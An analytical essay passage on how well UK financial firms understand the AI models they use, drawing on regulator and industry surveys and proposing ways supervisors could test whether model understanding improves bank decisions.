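*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services – 2024*, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The main cause of partial understanding was the use of other companies' models. Only 2% of the uses that firms described involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates the widespread use of AI agents, so it is not a guide to British banks today.

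We can't easily tell what the 34% of firms meant by "complete understanding". A firm with ten scorecards could truthfully claim it, while one with a neural network might have meant that its staff could read the SHAP reports. There is reason to doubt such answers, because participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment most often felt they had understood the AI when they read arguments that a different model had written. The firms that reported partial understanding may have thought harder about the question.

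In another survey, by the Institute of International Finance and the consultancy EY, financial firms raised explainability with their regulators more often than any other AI issue. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite this as a sign that explainability is important. The survey is good evidence that firms worry about explanations, but it doesn't show whether they worry because they can't tell if their models work, or only because they can't tell what an examiner will accept.

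Establishing whether understanding a model improves a bank's decisions would require comparing how models performed after banks had examined them in different ways. A survey of opinions cannot establish this. Banks already hold some of the necessary records. Supervisors could ask each bank how many models its validators rejected last year, whether a test result or something about the model's design led to each rejection, and how many approved models later had to be withdrawn. The answers would not show how the rejected models would have performed. A bank could partly find out by running a few rejected models alongside the approved ones, without acting on the rejected models' decisions, and comparing how well they predicted.
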